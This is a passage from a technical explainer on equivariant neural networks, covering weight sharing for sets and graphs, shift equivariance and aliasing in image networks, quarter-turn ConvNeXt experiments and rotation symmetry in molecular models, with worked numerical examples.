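Elements usually have several features, such as an atom's charge and mass. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) gives the general form of an equivariant layer for this case: one matrix acts on the element's own features, and another acts on the sum of the other elements' features. With 1,000 elements and 64 features each, an unconstrained layer that returns the same number of features has about 4.1 billion weights, and the equivariant one has 8,192. The equivariant layer's weight count doesn't depend on the number of elements, so the same weights work for a longer or shorter list. The computing time grows only in proportion to the number of elements, because the layer computes the total over all elements once and reuses it.

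For a single output that does not depend on the order of the inputs, Q is the identity. The entries in each row of W must then be equal, so the layer can only add up the elements and multiply the sum by a weight.

### Why the activation doesn't break it

An activation that applies the same function to every unit commutes with any reordering. For example, applying it to (3, −1) and then swapping the two entries gives the same pair as swapping them first. An equivariant linear layer followed by such an activation is therefore equivariant, and so is any stack of these layers.

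This argument depends on the symmetry being a reordering. A quarter turn is not a reordering, because it sends the point (x, y) to (−y, x). It takes (0, 1) to (−1, 0), which the ReLU maps to (0, 0). Applying the ReLU first leaves (0, 1) unchanged, and the turn then gives (−1, 0) instead.

Bökman and Kahl use a lemma by Godfrey and co-workers about which symmetries the ReLU allows. If ReLU(Ax) = B·ReLU(x) for all x and both matrices are invertible, then A = B, and A only reorders the units and multiplies them by positive numbers. When x is −1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, the right side is 0, so no entry of A can be negative. Setting that coordinate to 1 instead shows that A = B. A row of A also can't have two positive entries. If they were 2 and 3, for example, the input (3, −2) would give ReLU(6 − 6) = 0 on the left but 2·3 = 6 on the right. Molecular models that respect continuous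 rotations therefore need other kinds of activation.

### What Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove

In *Equivariance Through Parameter-Sharing*, Ravanbakhsh, Schneider and Póczos (2017) extend weight sharing to any finite group that reorders the inputs and outputs, possibly in different ways. They draw the layer as a graph with edges from inputs to outputs, where edges of the same colour share a weight. The weight of an edge with several colours is the sum of those colours' weights. The activation must be strictly monotonic and act on each unit separately.

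By their theorem, if a pair of reorderings, one of the inputs and one of the outputs, takes every edge to an edge with the same colours, then the layer is equivariant under that pair, whatever values the shared weights have. If the shared weights all differ, the theorem also guarantees that the layer is equivariant under no other pair.

The second direction is too strong as stated. In their own two-weight layer, λ = 0 and γ = 1 are different values, but they make every output the sum of all the inputs. Reordering the inputs alone then leaves the outputs unchanged, although the colours don't allow this. The proof in their appendix shows only that any other pair of reorderings fails for at least one setting of the weights.

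This line of work studies which symmetries a given colouring produces. For a single linear layer, we know exactly which weights a given symmetry permits, because the commuting condition is necessary and sufficient for equivariance.

To build a layer for a given group, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assign one shared weight to each orbit of edges, meaning each set of input-output connections that the group maps onto one another. Suppose the inputs are the marks of 500 pupils in 20 classes of 25, and neither the order of the classes nor the order of the pupils within a class matters. There are three orbits: connections from a pupil to the same pupil, to a classmate, and to a pupil in another class. The layer therefore has three weights instead of 250,000. The same method gives convolution, which image networks use, when the group consists of shifts.

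The recipe sometimes builds in more symmetry than the designer asked for. A reordering is even if it consists of an even number of swaps. With four or more inputs, the even reorderings produce the same two orbits of weights as all reorderings. If an odd reordering moves a weight to the desired position, then also swapping two elements not involved in that position makes the reordering even and leaves the weight there. A layer that is equivariant under even reorderings is therefore equivariant under all of them.

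This excludes functions that the designer may want. Even reorderings leave the product of all differences xᵢ − xⱼ with i < j unchanged, and odd ones change its sign. The product is 12 at (0, 1, 2, 3) and −12 at (1, 0, 2, 3). If every layer holds one list of features per element, the network returns the same number at both points, so its error is at least 12 at one of them. More generally, Navarro and Wilkinson note that for certain groups, linear layers with activations applied to each unit separately can't approximate every equivariant function.

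### A symmetric input forces a symmetric output

Suppose a transformation g leaves the input x unchanged, so g·x = x. For any equivariant function f,

f(x) = f(g·x) = g·f(x),

so g leaves the output unchanged too. The proof uses nothing but equivariance, so neither more units nor more training can get around it.

In a set, two identical elements always receive identical outputs. In a graph, a layer typically combines each node's number with the sum over its neighbours:

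output = w₁Bx + w₂x,

where the matrix B has a 1 for each pair of connected nodes and 0 elsewhere. Relabelling the nodes replaces B by PBPᵀ and x by Px. Since PᵀP = I, the output becomes w₁PBPᵀPx + w₂Px = P(w₁Bx + w₂x), so the layer is equivariant under every relabelling.

In a chain of three nodes, A–B–C, where every node starts with the value 1, one layer with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 gives (3, 4, 3) and the next gives (10, 14, 10). Swapping A and C leaves the chain unchanged, so the two ends stay equal at every depth, and no equivariant network can pick out just one of them. A designer can break the tie by giving each node a different label, but the output may then depend on which node got which label, so equivariance is no longer guaranteed for the original graph.

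### What set and graph networks can't tell apart

Other limits come from the layers and not from the symmetry. *Deep Sets* proves that if the possible elements can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every function of a set that ignores the order has the form

ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + …)

for suitable functions φ and ρ. One way to see this is to let φ turn element k into 10⁻ᵏ. The set {2, 5} then has the sum 0.01001, and its digits reveal the members, so ρ can look up the right answer. A real network can't store so many digits, and this φ doesn't extend to arbitrary real numbers.

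*On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) reports that, for continuous functions on sets of up to p real numbers, p features in the sum are enough, and that fewer features are not enough in general.

Computing the maximum of two numbers from a sum of continuous features takes two features per number. Suppose one were enough, so that max(x, y) = ρ(φ(x) + φ(y)), where φ is continuous and returns a single number. Setting y = x gives ρ(2φ(x)) = x, so φ never takes the same value twice and, being continuous, must be strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. If x starts at 3 and y at 1, we can lower x slightly and raise y just enough to keep φ(x) + φ(y) the same. The maximum falls, but the input to ρ is unchanged, which is a contradiction. The two features x and x² are enough. With s = x + y and q = x² + y², the maximum is (s + √(2q − s²))/2. For 2 and 5, s is 7 and q is 29,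 so the result is (7 + 3)/2 = 5.

With enough features, layers of the *Deep Sets* type can approximate every continuous function that does not depend on the order of its inputs. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* credits this result to two groups in 2017, and credits Segol and Lipman with extending it to equivariant functions in 2019.

The graph layer above has no such property. Suppose every node starts with the value 1 in two graphs, a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. Each node has two neighbours in both graphs, so each receives 2w₁ + w₂ after one layer, and all twelve nodes stay equal in every later layer. The network therefore returns the same answer for both graphs. Relabelling doesn't change the number of triangles in a graph, so equivariance allows a network to count them, but a network built from this layer can't. A layer that examined every group of three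 nodes could, but a graph with 1,000 nodes has about 166 million such groups.

### Must every layer be equivariant?

If every layer of a network is equivariant, the whole network is too. Requiring this of every layer would be needlessly restrictive if many equivariant networks had non-equivariant layers. Bökman and Kahl give an example of such a network, but its output weight is 0, so the non-equivariant layer has no effect on the output.

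They also found cases in which the layers have to be equivariant. One is a ReLU network with one hidden layer, equally many inputs, hidden units and outputs, and two invertible weight matrices. If such a network is equivariant, the symmetry must act on the hidden units by reordering them and multiplying them by positive numbers, and each layer must be equivariant. If a network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and swapping the inputs never changes the output, they prove that some network of the same size with equivariant layers computes the same function.

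The restriction can make a very small network less accurate. For example, f(x) = |x| doesn't change when x changes sign. In a network with one hidden ReLU unit and no biases, the layers are equivariant only if the input weight is 0, so the network always returns 0. The unconstrained network ReLU(x) is exact for positive x and has half the average error of the equivariant one on data that are symmetric about 0. With two hidden units, an equivariant network can be exact, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

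Bökman and Kahl suspect that something similar happens in image recognition. A photograph of an elephant shows the skin's texture in many orientations, so a small network can recognise the texture in one orientation and use its remaining units for something else. It would give the same answer for such a photograph and its mirror image, but would not do so for every possible image.

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general result in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*. They assume that the network is identifiable, meaning that two settings of the weights compute the same function only if they differ by a relabelling of the hidden units. For the tanh activation, a relabelling can reorder the units and flip their signs.

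The proof transforms an equivariant network's input by g and undoes the transformation at the output, which leaves the function unchanged. The weights of the first and last layers can absorb these changes, giving a second setting of the weights for the same function. By identifiability, the two settings differ only by a relabelling of the hidden units. Transforming the input by g therefore relabels the units in each hidden layer, and every layer is equivariant under that action. For networks with idle or duplicate units, an extra step replaces the weights with an equivalent setting that removes the irrelevant units.

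Mathematicians have proved identifiability for networks with tanh and many sigmoid-like activations, but it is an open problem for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is that a pair of ReLU units can pass a signal through a layer unchanged. The theorem doesn't cover skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and the proof doesn't apply to networks built from *Deep Sets* layers. The theorem also doesn't determine how the hidden units transform, so a designer has to choose this in advance. In the experiments of Xie and Smidt, a poor choice could block training.

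Trained networks fit the theory approximately. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks on small photographs from CIFAR-10, with a penalty for responding differently to mirror images. They measured how well a single matrix could predict the hidden units' response to a mirrored image from their response to the original. In networks trained to reconstruct the image, the error after the first activation was 2.9% with tanh and 40% with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The GELU error fell to 11% after the next linear layer, as expected if the first layer uses pairs of units to bypass the activation.

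Bökman and Kahl tested larger image networks by averaging each network's weights with those of its mirrored copy, after reordering the copy's units to match the original as closely as possible. If every layer is equivariant under mirroring, the two sets of weights are the same and averaging doesn't change them. The table shows the results for VGG11 on CIFAR-10.

| Training or design | Accuracy | Relative difference between outputs for an image and its mirror image | Relative loss of accuracy after averaging |
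|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored copies of the training images | 90.1% | 28% | 4.0% |
| The same, plus a penalty for differing outputs | 89.2% | 6.3% | 0.2% |
| Equivariant layers by construction, half as many weights | 89.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

Averaging two separately trained networks of the first kind reduced accuracy by 5.1%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the penalty reduced the accuracy loss from 3.8% to 0.5% for ResNet50. So networks that learn the symmetry well tend to learn nearly equivariant layers. But only the network whose layers are equivariant by construction is guaranteed to respect the symmetry, up to rounding errors and details such as how a layer treats the edge of the picture.

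### The benefit for generalisation

A network with fewer free weights should need fewer training examples. Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) point out in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* that earlier theory only lowered upper bounds on the error, which doesn't prove that the error itself falls. They calculate the improvement exactly for linear models.

The setting has d inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and k outputs. The true relation is linear and equivariant, and the training data contain noise with variance σ². An ordinary least-squares fit to N examples gives one model, and averaging that model over the group gives its equivariant version. If N is greater than d + 1, the equivariant version's expected test error is lower by

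σ²(dk − m)/(N − d − 1),

where dk is the number of weights without the constraint and m is the number of free weights with it.

For all reorderings of 10 inputs and 10 outputs, dk is 100 and m is 2. With 100 examples, the gain is 98σ²/89, or about 1.10σ². The ordinary fit's error beyond the unavoidable noise is 100σ²/89, so the constraint removes 98% of it. With 1,000 examples, the gain falls to about 0.10σ² because the ordinary fit is already accurate. With fewer examples than inputs, the formula changes but the gain remains positive.

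The theorem assumes that the symmetry is correct and covers only linear models with normally distributed inputs. Yeh and colleagues give a formula for the error when the sharing is wrong, in a problem where they estimate several averages from noisy data and some of the averages may share one value. Suppose two true averages are 1 and 3, and the model wrongly ties them together. Both estimates then centre on 2, which adds 2 to the total squared error however much data there is. But with N examples and noise variance σ², sharing halves the error due to noise from 2σ²/N to σ²/N. If σ² = 20, the wrong constraint gives lower error with fewer than 10 examples and higher error with more.

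Yeh and colleagues use this trade-off to find the sharing pattern from data. They fit the weights on one part of the data and choose the pattern on another, because the pattern with no sharing would always fit best if they used the same data for both. The pattern they find guarantees the symmetry it encodes, but it may not be the right pattern.

Navarro and Wilkinson trained networks to predict the alignment of rod-like molecules from synthetic images, approximating rotations by reordering the pixels of a disc. Seven networks with shared weights, for groups of 4 to 256 rotations, had lower errors than unconstrained networks with roughly as many weights, even when the unconstrained networks also trained on rotated copies of the images. The errors fell as the number of rotations grew.

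### Attention and word order

Self-attention is the layer through which transformers, the networks behind current language models, exchange information between tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Let X be a matrix with one row of features per token. In the notation of Shahverdi and colleagues, one attention head computes

softmax(XAXᵀ)·XV,

where A and V are weight matrices. XAXᵀ contains a score for each pair of tokens. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and each token's output is the average of the rows of XV with these numbers as weights.

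Reordering the tokens replaces X by PX. The scores become P(XAXᵀ)Pᵀ, so their rows and columns move together, and the softmax preserves this because it treats every row alike and doesn't depend on the order within a row. The output is

P·softmax(XAXᵀ)·PᵀP·XV = P·softmax(XAXᵀ)·XV,

which is the old output in the new order. A and V can have any values, because the layer's form already ensures the sharing: the same matrices act on every token. The other parts of a transformer process each token separately with shared weights, so the whole network is equivariant under reordering as long as it has no information about positions.

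This symmetry is wrong for language, because such a network computes the same output for each word in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". Transformers therefore usually add information about position, often by adding to each token a vector that depends only on the token's place in the sequence. If E is the matrix of these vectors, the reordered sentence enters the network as PX + E, whereas the proof requires P(X + E). The two are equal only if PE = E, meaning the reordering moves tokens only between places with the same vector. If all the vectors differ, the proof no longer covers any reordering.

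Many language models also let each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, which breaks permutation equivariance even without position vectors. After one such layer, the last token's output doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens. After two layers it can, because the first layer makes each earlier token's output depend on which tokens came before it.

A transformer with position vectors can still learn a symmetry. Shahverdi and colleagues infer from their theorem that if an identifiable attention network is equivariant under some reorderings of the tokens, its position vectors must have the matching symmetry. Whether deep networks with softmax attention are identifiable is an open question. Shahverdi and colleagues also trained a small image network to respect mirroring. When the input picture was mirrored, most of the network's eight attention heads produced approximately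 mirrored attention patterns, and two of the heads also exchanged roles.

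## Image networks and shifted or rotated pictures

Convolution, the standard layer of image networks, uses the same weights at every position in the image. Under simple assumptions, a single convolution layer can be proved exactly equivariant to shifts, but most image networks contain other steps that break this equivariance.

### Convolution as weight sharing

Take a row of four pixels, and suppose for now that it wraps around, so a number pushed off the right end comes back on the left. A linear layer with four inputs and four outputs has 16 weights. The commuting condition for shifts requires the weight from input j to output i to equal the weight from input j + 1 to output i + 1. The weight can therefore depend only on how far the input lies from the output, which leaves four free weights. One such matrix is

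| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| **Output 2** | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Output 3** | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Output 4** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

Each output is twice the input at the same position minus the input to its left, with the row wrapping around at the ends. The row (1, 3, 0, 2) gives (0, 5, −3, 4). Shifting the row one place to the right gives (2, 1, 3, 0), and the layer turns this into (4, 0, 5, −3), which is the old output shifted one place to the right.

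The weights 2 and −1 form the layer's filter. The symmetry doesn't require the zeros, but designers add them because nearby pixels matter most. For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels with one number per pixel, an unconstrained layer of this kind has about 2.5 billion weights. Sharing weights reduces that to 50,176, and limiting the filter to 3 × 3 pixels reduces it to nine. Diaconu and Worrall (2019) note in *Learning to Convolve* that any linear map that commutes with shifts can be written as a convolution.

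As with reordering, activations that treat every position alike preserve the symmetry. If a stack of convolutions ends by adding up the outputs at all positions, the result is invariant. In the example, both outputs add up to 6. Azulay and Weiss point out in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) that this holds for any picture, including one unlike any in the training data.

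### Borders

Real pictures don't wrap around. If the layer instead treats everything outside the row as 0, (1, 3, 0, 2) gives (2, 5, −3, 4). Moving the row one place to the left pushes the 1 out of the frame and leaves (3, 0, 2, 0), which gives (6, −3, 4, −2). The first output should now be 5, but it is 6 because the layer treats the missing 1 as 0. Each additional layer with this filter carries the error one pixel further into the picture.

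Researchers who want to study other causes therefore often test with wraparound shifts, although no camera produces them. The alternative is to crop two overlapping frames from a larger photograph, but then each frame contains some pixels that the other lacks.

### A one-pixel shift through a stride-2 layer

Image networks also shrink the picture several times, which saves computation. A layer with stride 2 keeps only every second output. With wraparound, the layer above then behaves as follows.

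| Input | All four outputs | Outputs kept | Sum of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 3, 0, 2) | (0, 5, −3, 4) | (0, −3) | −3 |
| Shifted by one: (2, 1, 3, 0) | (4, 0, 5, −3) | (4, 5) | 9 |
| Shifted by two: (0, 2, 1, 3) | (−3, 4, 0, 5) | (−3, 0) | −3 |

After a shift by two pixels, the kept outputs are the old ones moved by one place. After a shift by one pixel, they are different numbers, and their sum is no longer invariant. Every odd shift has this problem, because a shift by 2m + 1 pixels gives the same result as a shift by one pixel, moved by m places, as *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) shows.

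Each further stride-2 layer doubles the smallest shift to which a network is exactly equivariant. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) confirmed this by comparing a VGG network's internal features for every possible shift. After five such layers, exact equivariance holds only for shifts by multiples of 32 pixels. Zhang's pictures were 32 pixels wide, so no actual shift qualified. Azulay and Weiss put the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2 at 60, so exact equivariance holds for only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts.

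The cause is aliasing. If a row of features alternates between 1 and 0, keeping every second value returns either all ones or all zeros, depending on where the row starts. Fine stripes therefore become a flat area, and a one-pixel shift decides whether it is bright or dark. By the sampling theorem, samples capture a signal fully only if there are at least two for each cycle of its fastest variation. Azulay and Weiss prove that if the features vary slowly enough for this, the sum over the kept positions doesn't change when the picture shifts.

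### How often trained networks changed their answers

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on networks that were standard at the time. They took 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet and moved or resized each by a single pixel. When they cropped the photographs as in training, three networks from one software library changed their answer for 6% to 7% of them. When they shrank each photograph and placed it on a black background, the same networks changed their answer for 18% to 20%. The highest rate for any network and test was close to 30%. They applied the same small change to every photograph instead of searching for a shift that would fool the network.

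Azulay and Weiss found that training on randomly cropped photographs taught the networks to ignore shifts mainly in photographs similar to the training data. People tend to photograph a dog from close up with its face in the centre, and the networks rarely changed their answer when such a picture was shifted. On the least typical pictures, they changed it almost 30% of the time.

Zhang tested image networks on two random shifts of the same ImageNet photograph. ResNet50, a popular network, gave the same answer for both in 89.2% of cases, and the older AlexNet did so in 78.2%.

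The simplest fix is to use a network that never shrinks the picture. Azulay and Weiss trained one on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. It was exactly invariant to shifts, and its accuracy was roughly 80%, about the same as a version with strides. Keeping larger pictures at full size takes too much computation. Zhang estimates that it would multiply the computation by 4 in the second block of VGG's layers and by 256 in the fifth.

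### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's fix is to blur the features before discarding any. He illustrates the problem with max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each window. With windows of two and stride 2, the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1) gives (0, 1, 0, 1). Shifting the row by one pixel changes the output to (1, 1, 1, 1).

Max-pooling with stride 2 computes the maximum at every position, which is harmless, and then drops every second result. Between these steps, Zhang inserts a blur that replaces each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. The two results become (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). They still differ, but they now have the same average, because the blur sends half of each value to even positions and half to odd ones.

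With a slightly wider blur, ResNet50 gave two shifted copies of an ImageNet picture the same label 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%. Its accuracy also rose from 76.2% to 77.0%, which Zhang hadn't expected, since blurring removes information. In a timing test on a version of VGG, the widest blur added 12.3% to the time per picture.

Blurring doesn't restore the guarantee, because a later activation can undo its effect. Azulay and Weiss give the example of a single 1 in a row of zeros. A blur with the weights (1, 4, 6, 4, 1) and stride 2 returns (0, 4, 4, 0), or (1, 6, 1, 0) if the 1 is one place further to the left. Both outputs add up to 8. But subtracting 5 and then applying a ReLU turns the first into all zeros and the second into (0, 1, 0, 0), so the sums become 0 and 1. Their table lists the second sum as 6, but the sums differ either way. In their tests on small photographs against a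 black background, networks with Zhang's blur still changed their answer about 15% of the time.

### Choosing the grid by its content

A second repair gives an exact guarantee for whole-pixel shifts with wraparound. Ordinary subsampling keeps every other value, starting with the first, wherever the picture lies. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) instead proposes adaptive polyphase sampling, which compares the possible grids and keeps the one with the largest values overall.

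In the earlier example, the outputs (0, 5, −3, 4) contain the grids (0, −3) and (5, 4), whose squares add up to 9 and 41, so the layer keeps (5, 4). After a one-pixel shift, the outputs (4, 0, 5, −3) contain the grids (4, 5) and (0, −3), and the layer keeps (4, 5). These are the same numbers in a different order, so a final sum doesn't change. The rule fails only for exact ties. For (3, 5, 4, 0), the squares add up to 25 on both grids, and a layer that always takes the first grid in a tie would return different numbers after a shift.

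*Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) trains the network to choose the grid instead of using a fixed rule. It also adds a matching layer that enlarges the picture again, so that networks that return a whole picture are equivariant too.

### Fractions of a pixel

When a camera moves, the scene rarely shifts by a whole number of pixels. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends the guarantee to fractional shifts by treating the pixels as samples of a smooth signal. Strides preserve the guarantee if a filter first removes all variation that is too fast for the new grid. Activations are harder because they create new fast variation. Squaring a wave, for instance, doubles its frequency. The network therefore computes the signal on a finer grid, applies the activation there, filters the result and returns to the original grid. If the activation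 is a polynomial, a fine enough grid makes this exact.

Many current image networks are vision transformers, whose tokens are square patches of the picture. The stride problem is severe in these networks because cutting a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels is a layer with stride 16, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Position vectors also break the shift symmetry.

In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) removed the position vectors and replaced the single cut with several small, filtered steps. They also started from a design whose attention scores compare features rather than patches. Each score is a sum over all patches, so moving the whole picture leaves it unchanged. They trained three versions of the same transformer on ImageNet and tested them with wraparound shifts.

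| | Ordinary transformer | Adaptive polyphase sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Same answer after a whole-pixel shift | 91.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Same answer after a half-pixel shift | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy under the worst whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Training time in hours | 69 | 98 | 487 |

The alias-free version took seven times as long to train as the ordinary one, mostly because of the filtering. It is also not exactly invariant. Polynomial activations made the network much less accurate, so Michaeli and Soudry kept an ordinary smooth activation. No guarantee applied when the shifts moved part of the picture out of the frame, as a real camera would, but the alias-free version was still more robust to these shifts than the other networks compared.

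### Recent measurements

Some large networks now tolerate shifts well without any guarantee. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2, a vision transformer that many researchers use as a ready-made source of image features. A single linear layer on top of it marked the objects in photographs, and was scored on how well the marked regions overlapped the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The score was 0.762 on the original photographs and 0.760 after a wraparound shift, but only 0.476 when the photographs were upside down and 0.456 after a quarter turn.

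Lin, Farrahi and Cai (2026), in *SEIS*, studied the layers of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They rotated, moved and rescaled each picture slightly and measured how much of a layer's original response a linear map could recover from its new one. The score, which is 1 if nothing is lost, was about 0.95 in the early layers and about 0.45 in the deepest. Training on pictures with the same kinds of changes raised the deepest layers' score to about 0.62, so augmentation preserved more of the symmetry but far from all of it.

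### Why quarter turns are special

A quarter turn can be exact because it moves every pixel of a square picture onto a pixel position within the same frame. Only quarter turns and their repeats do this. If one pixel is at the centre of rotation and its neighbour is at (1, 0), rotating by an angle θ moves the neighbour to (cos θ, sin θ). To land on a pixel, both coordinates must be whole numbers. Their squares add up to 1, so one must be 0 and the other 1 or −1, which happens only at multiples of 90 degrees. A turn by 45 degrees moves the neighbour to about (0.71, 0.71), between four pixels.

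When a picture is rotated by an angle that isn't a multiple of 90 degrees, a network has to estimate the values between pixels, usually by a weighted average of the nearest ones. Diaconu and Worrall show that this breaks the proof of equivariance, which requires that rotating the picture and the filter together leaves the sum of their products unchanged. Suppose that both are 0 everywhere except for a 1 at (1, 0), so the sum is 1. After a 45-degree turn with this averaging, both contain about 0.59 at (1, 1) and 0.21 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sum is only 0.43. Diaconu and Worrall therefore train the rotated versions of the filters on examples instead of calculating them, which makes the network less sensitive to rotation but gives no exact guarantee.

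Cohen and Welling's layer for quarter turns applies every filter in four orientations, producing four maps of the picture. When the picture turns, each map turns with it and the four maps trade places in a cycle, because the turned filter now detects what the upright one detected before. The next layer can treat the four maps like the row of four pixels that wraps around. The weight between two maps may depend only on the angle between their orientations, so mixing them takes four free weights instead of 16. Summing over the four maps and all positions at the end gives the same answer whichever way up the picture is.

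### A modern network with quarter turns built in

Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built symmetry under 90-degree rotations into ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that rivals vision transformers. Their version, ConvNeXt-C4, has the same number of layers and also outputs 768 features per picture, but organises them as 192 features in each of four orientations. Sharing weights across orientations cuts the number of weights from 50.3 million to 8.4 million and the amount of arithmetic by 37%.

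They trained both networks three times on each of nine collections of labelled pictures, with about 3,300 to 262,000 training images per collection. They also trained an ordinary ConvNeXt on pictures rotated by random quarter turns. In a second experiment, they trained both networks on ImageNet and then adapted them to each collection. The table shows the accuracy for five of the collections and the average over all nine.

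| Collection | ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt, turned training pictures | ConvNeXt-C4 | ConvNeXt after ImageNet | ConvNeXt-C4 after ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 56.1% | 47.0% | 71.4% | 95.7% | 94.3% |
| Aircraft | 29.1% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 86.3% | 82.2% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 35.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Food | 69.4% | 68.9% | 79.0% | 85.2% | 84.1% |
| PCam (tissue slides) | 83.2% | 82.5% | 85.0% | 90.4% | 90.0% |
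| Average of all nine | 57.3% | 49.5% | 67.5% | 84.5% | 81.6% |

Without ImageNet, ConvNeXt-C4 was more accurate on every collection, by 10.3 percentage points on average. The advantage shrank as the collections grew. A straight line fitted to the nine results falls by 9.7 points for every tenfold increase in training images, from about 14 points at 10,000 images to 4 at 100,000, and reaches zero at about 267,000.

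Pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy more than the constraint did. It also put the ordinary network 2.8 points ahead of ConvNeXt-C4, which had been ahead without pretraining. Pretraining helped the ordinary network most on the datasets where the constraint had also helped most. This suggests that the ordinary network can learn much of what the constraint builds in if it trains on enough other pictures.

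Hölzl and colleagues conclude that the size of the collection predicts the benefit but the symmetry of its pictures doesn't. Aircraft photographs, which nearly always have the same side up, gained the most (27.9 points), while tissue slides, which have no natural orientation, gained only 1.9. However, the tissue slides are also the largest collection and the aircraft the second smallest, so these two cases can't show whether size or symmetry explains the difference.

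### The guarantee and the best-scoring network

The ConvNeXt-C4 in the table doesn't guarantee the same answer for a turned picture. Its features are equivariant, but its last layer is an ordinary linear classifier with separate weights for each orientation. After quarter turns, 69% of its answers stayed the same, compared with 66% for the ordinary ConvNeXt and 90% for the one trained on turned pictures.

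Hölzl and colleagues also tested a version that is invariant by construction, because it passes on only combinations of the four orientations that stay the same when the picture is turned. Its average accuracy was 62.5%, 5.0 points below the equivariant version but 5.3 points above the ordinary network. On SUN397 it was 8.1 points worse than the ordinary network. The test pictures were mostly the right way up, so the invariant version discarded useful information about orientation.

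### Limits of the study

The break-even point is uncertain. The nine collections differ in subject and number of categories as well as size. For example, the gain was 2.7 points on SUN397 but 7.6 on CIFAR-100, which is larger. Without the aircraft collection, the line falls by only 6.2 points per tenfold increase in size. Hölzl and colleagues repeated the experiment with two transformers, one of them equivariant under quarter turns, and again found an average gain of about 10.5 points. The decline with size was similar but not statistically significant, and the two transformers also differed in ways unrelated to symmetry.

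The ordinary ConvNeXt has six times as many weights as ConvNeXt-C4, which may be a disadvantage with only a few thousand pictures. Hölzl and colleagues reject this as the explanation for the gain, partly because the equivariant and invariant versions have the same number of weights but different accuracy. That comparison doesn't include an ordinary network of the smaller size. When they used a much smaller ConvNeXt design, the gain fell from 11.8 to 4.8 points. They take this as a hint that larger equivariant networks could gain more, but the gain would also shrink if part of it came from the ordinary network being too large for the data.

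The savings in arithmetic didn't make the network faster. After training, ConvNeXt-C4 at first processed 1,089 pictures a second, compared with 2,321 for ConvNeXt. Rearranging the computation and tuning the compiler brought both to about 2,410.

The study covers only quarter turns and classification. Neither ConvNeXt nor ConvNeXt-C4 is strictly equivariant to shifts, although Hölzl and colleagues describe ConvNeXt that way. Both networks shrink the picture with strided layers, so most one-pixel shifts change the features in ways that the proof doesn't cover.

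## Molecular models and rotation in space

Image networks can treat a quarter turn of a square picture as a reordering of its pixels. But a molecule can take infinitely many orientations, and most rotations change all the coordinates of its atoms. The molecule's energy has to stay the same in every orientation, and the forces on its atoms have to turn with it.

Rotation is harder to build into a molecular model than the other symmetries. Describing atoms by their positions relative to their neighbours removes the effect of shifts, and adding up the neighbours' contributions removes the effect of their order. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, call rotation the most involved part.

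### Why the usual layers fail

A rotation mixes the three coordinates of a position or force vector. As with the quarter turn in the plane, applying the ReLU before the rotation gives a different result from applying it afterwards. A network that applies the ReLU to each coordinate of a force would therefore predict forces that depend on how the molecule is oriented relative to the axes.

Rotation equivariance also leaves few free weights in the linear layers. Suppose a layer turns one vector into another with a 3 × 3 matrix W, which must commute with every rotation. A half turn about the x-axis changes the signs of y and z, so the weights that connect x with y or z must be zero. A half turn about the y-axis rules out the weights between y and z. The rotation that takes x to y, y to z and z to x makes the three remaining weights equal. W therefore has one free weight instead of nine, and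 the bias must be zero because only the zero vector is unchanged by every rotation. A layer with 64 vectors in and 64 out has 4,096 free weights instead of 36,864.

Image networks can handle quarter turns by copying every filter in all four orientations, but this method is of limited use in three dimensions. Apart from the symmetries of flat figures, the only finite sets of rotations closed under combination are those of the Platonic solids, and the largest, for the icosahedron, has 60 rotations. A finer set of orientations gives only approximate equivariance, and the computation grows with the number of copies.

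### Lengths and angles

The oldest exact solution is to give an ordinary network only numbers that rotation can't change, such as the distances between atoms, the angles between bonds and the twist around a bond. The network can then use any weights and any activation function.

Distances to nearby atoms are quick to compute but not always enough to distinguish two shapes. Suppose six identical atoms sit at the corners of either a regular hexagon or two separate equilateral triangles, all with sides of length 1. The graph layer would give the same output for both shapes. Adding distances doesn't help if the network looks only at neighbours within 1.5 units, because every atom then has two neighbours at distance 1. The angles differ, at 120 degrees in the hexagon and 60 in the triangles, but they take more computation because an atom with 20 neighbours has 20 distances and 190 angles.

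### Vectors multiplied by invariant numbers

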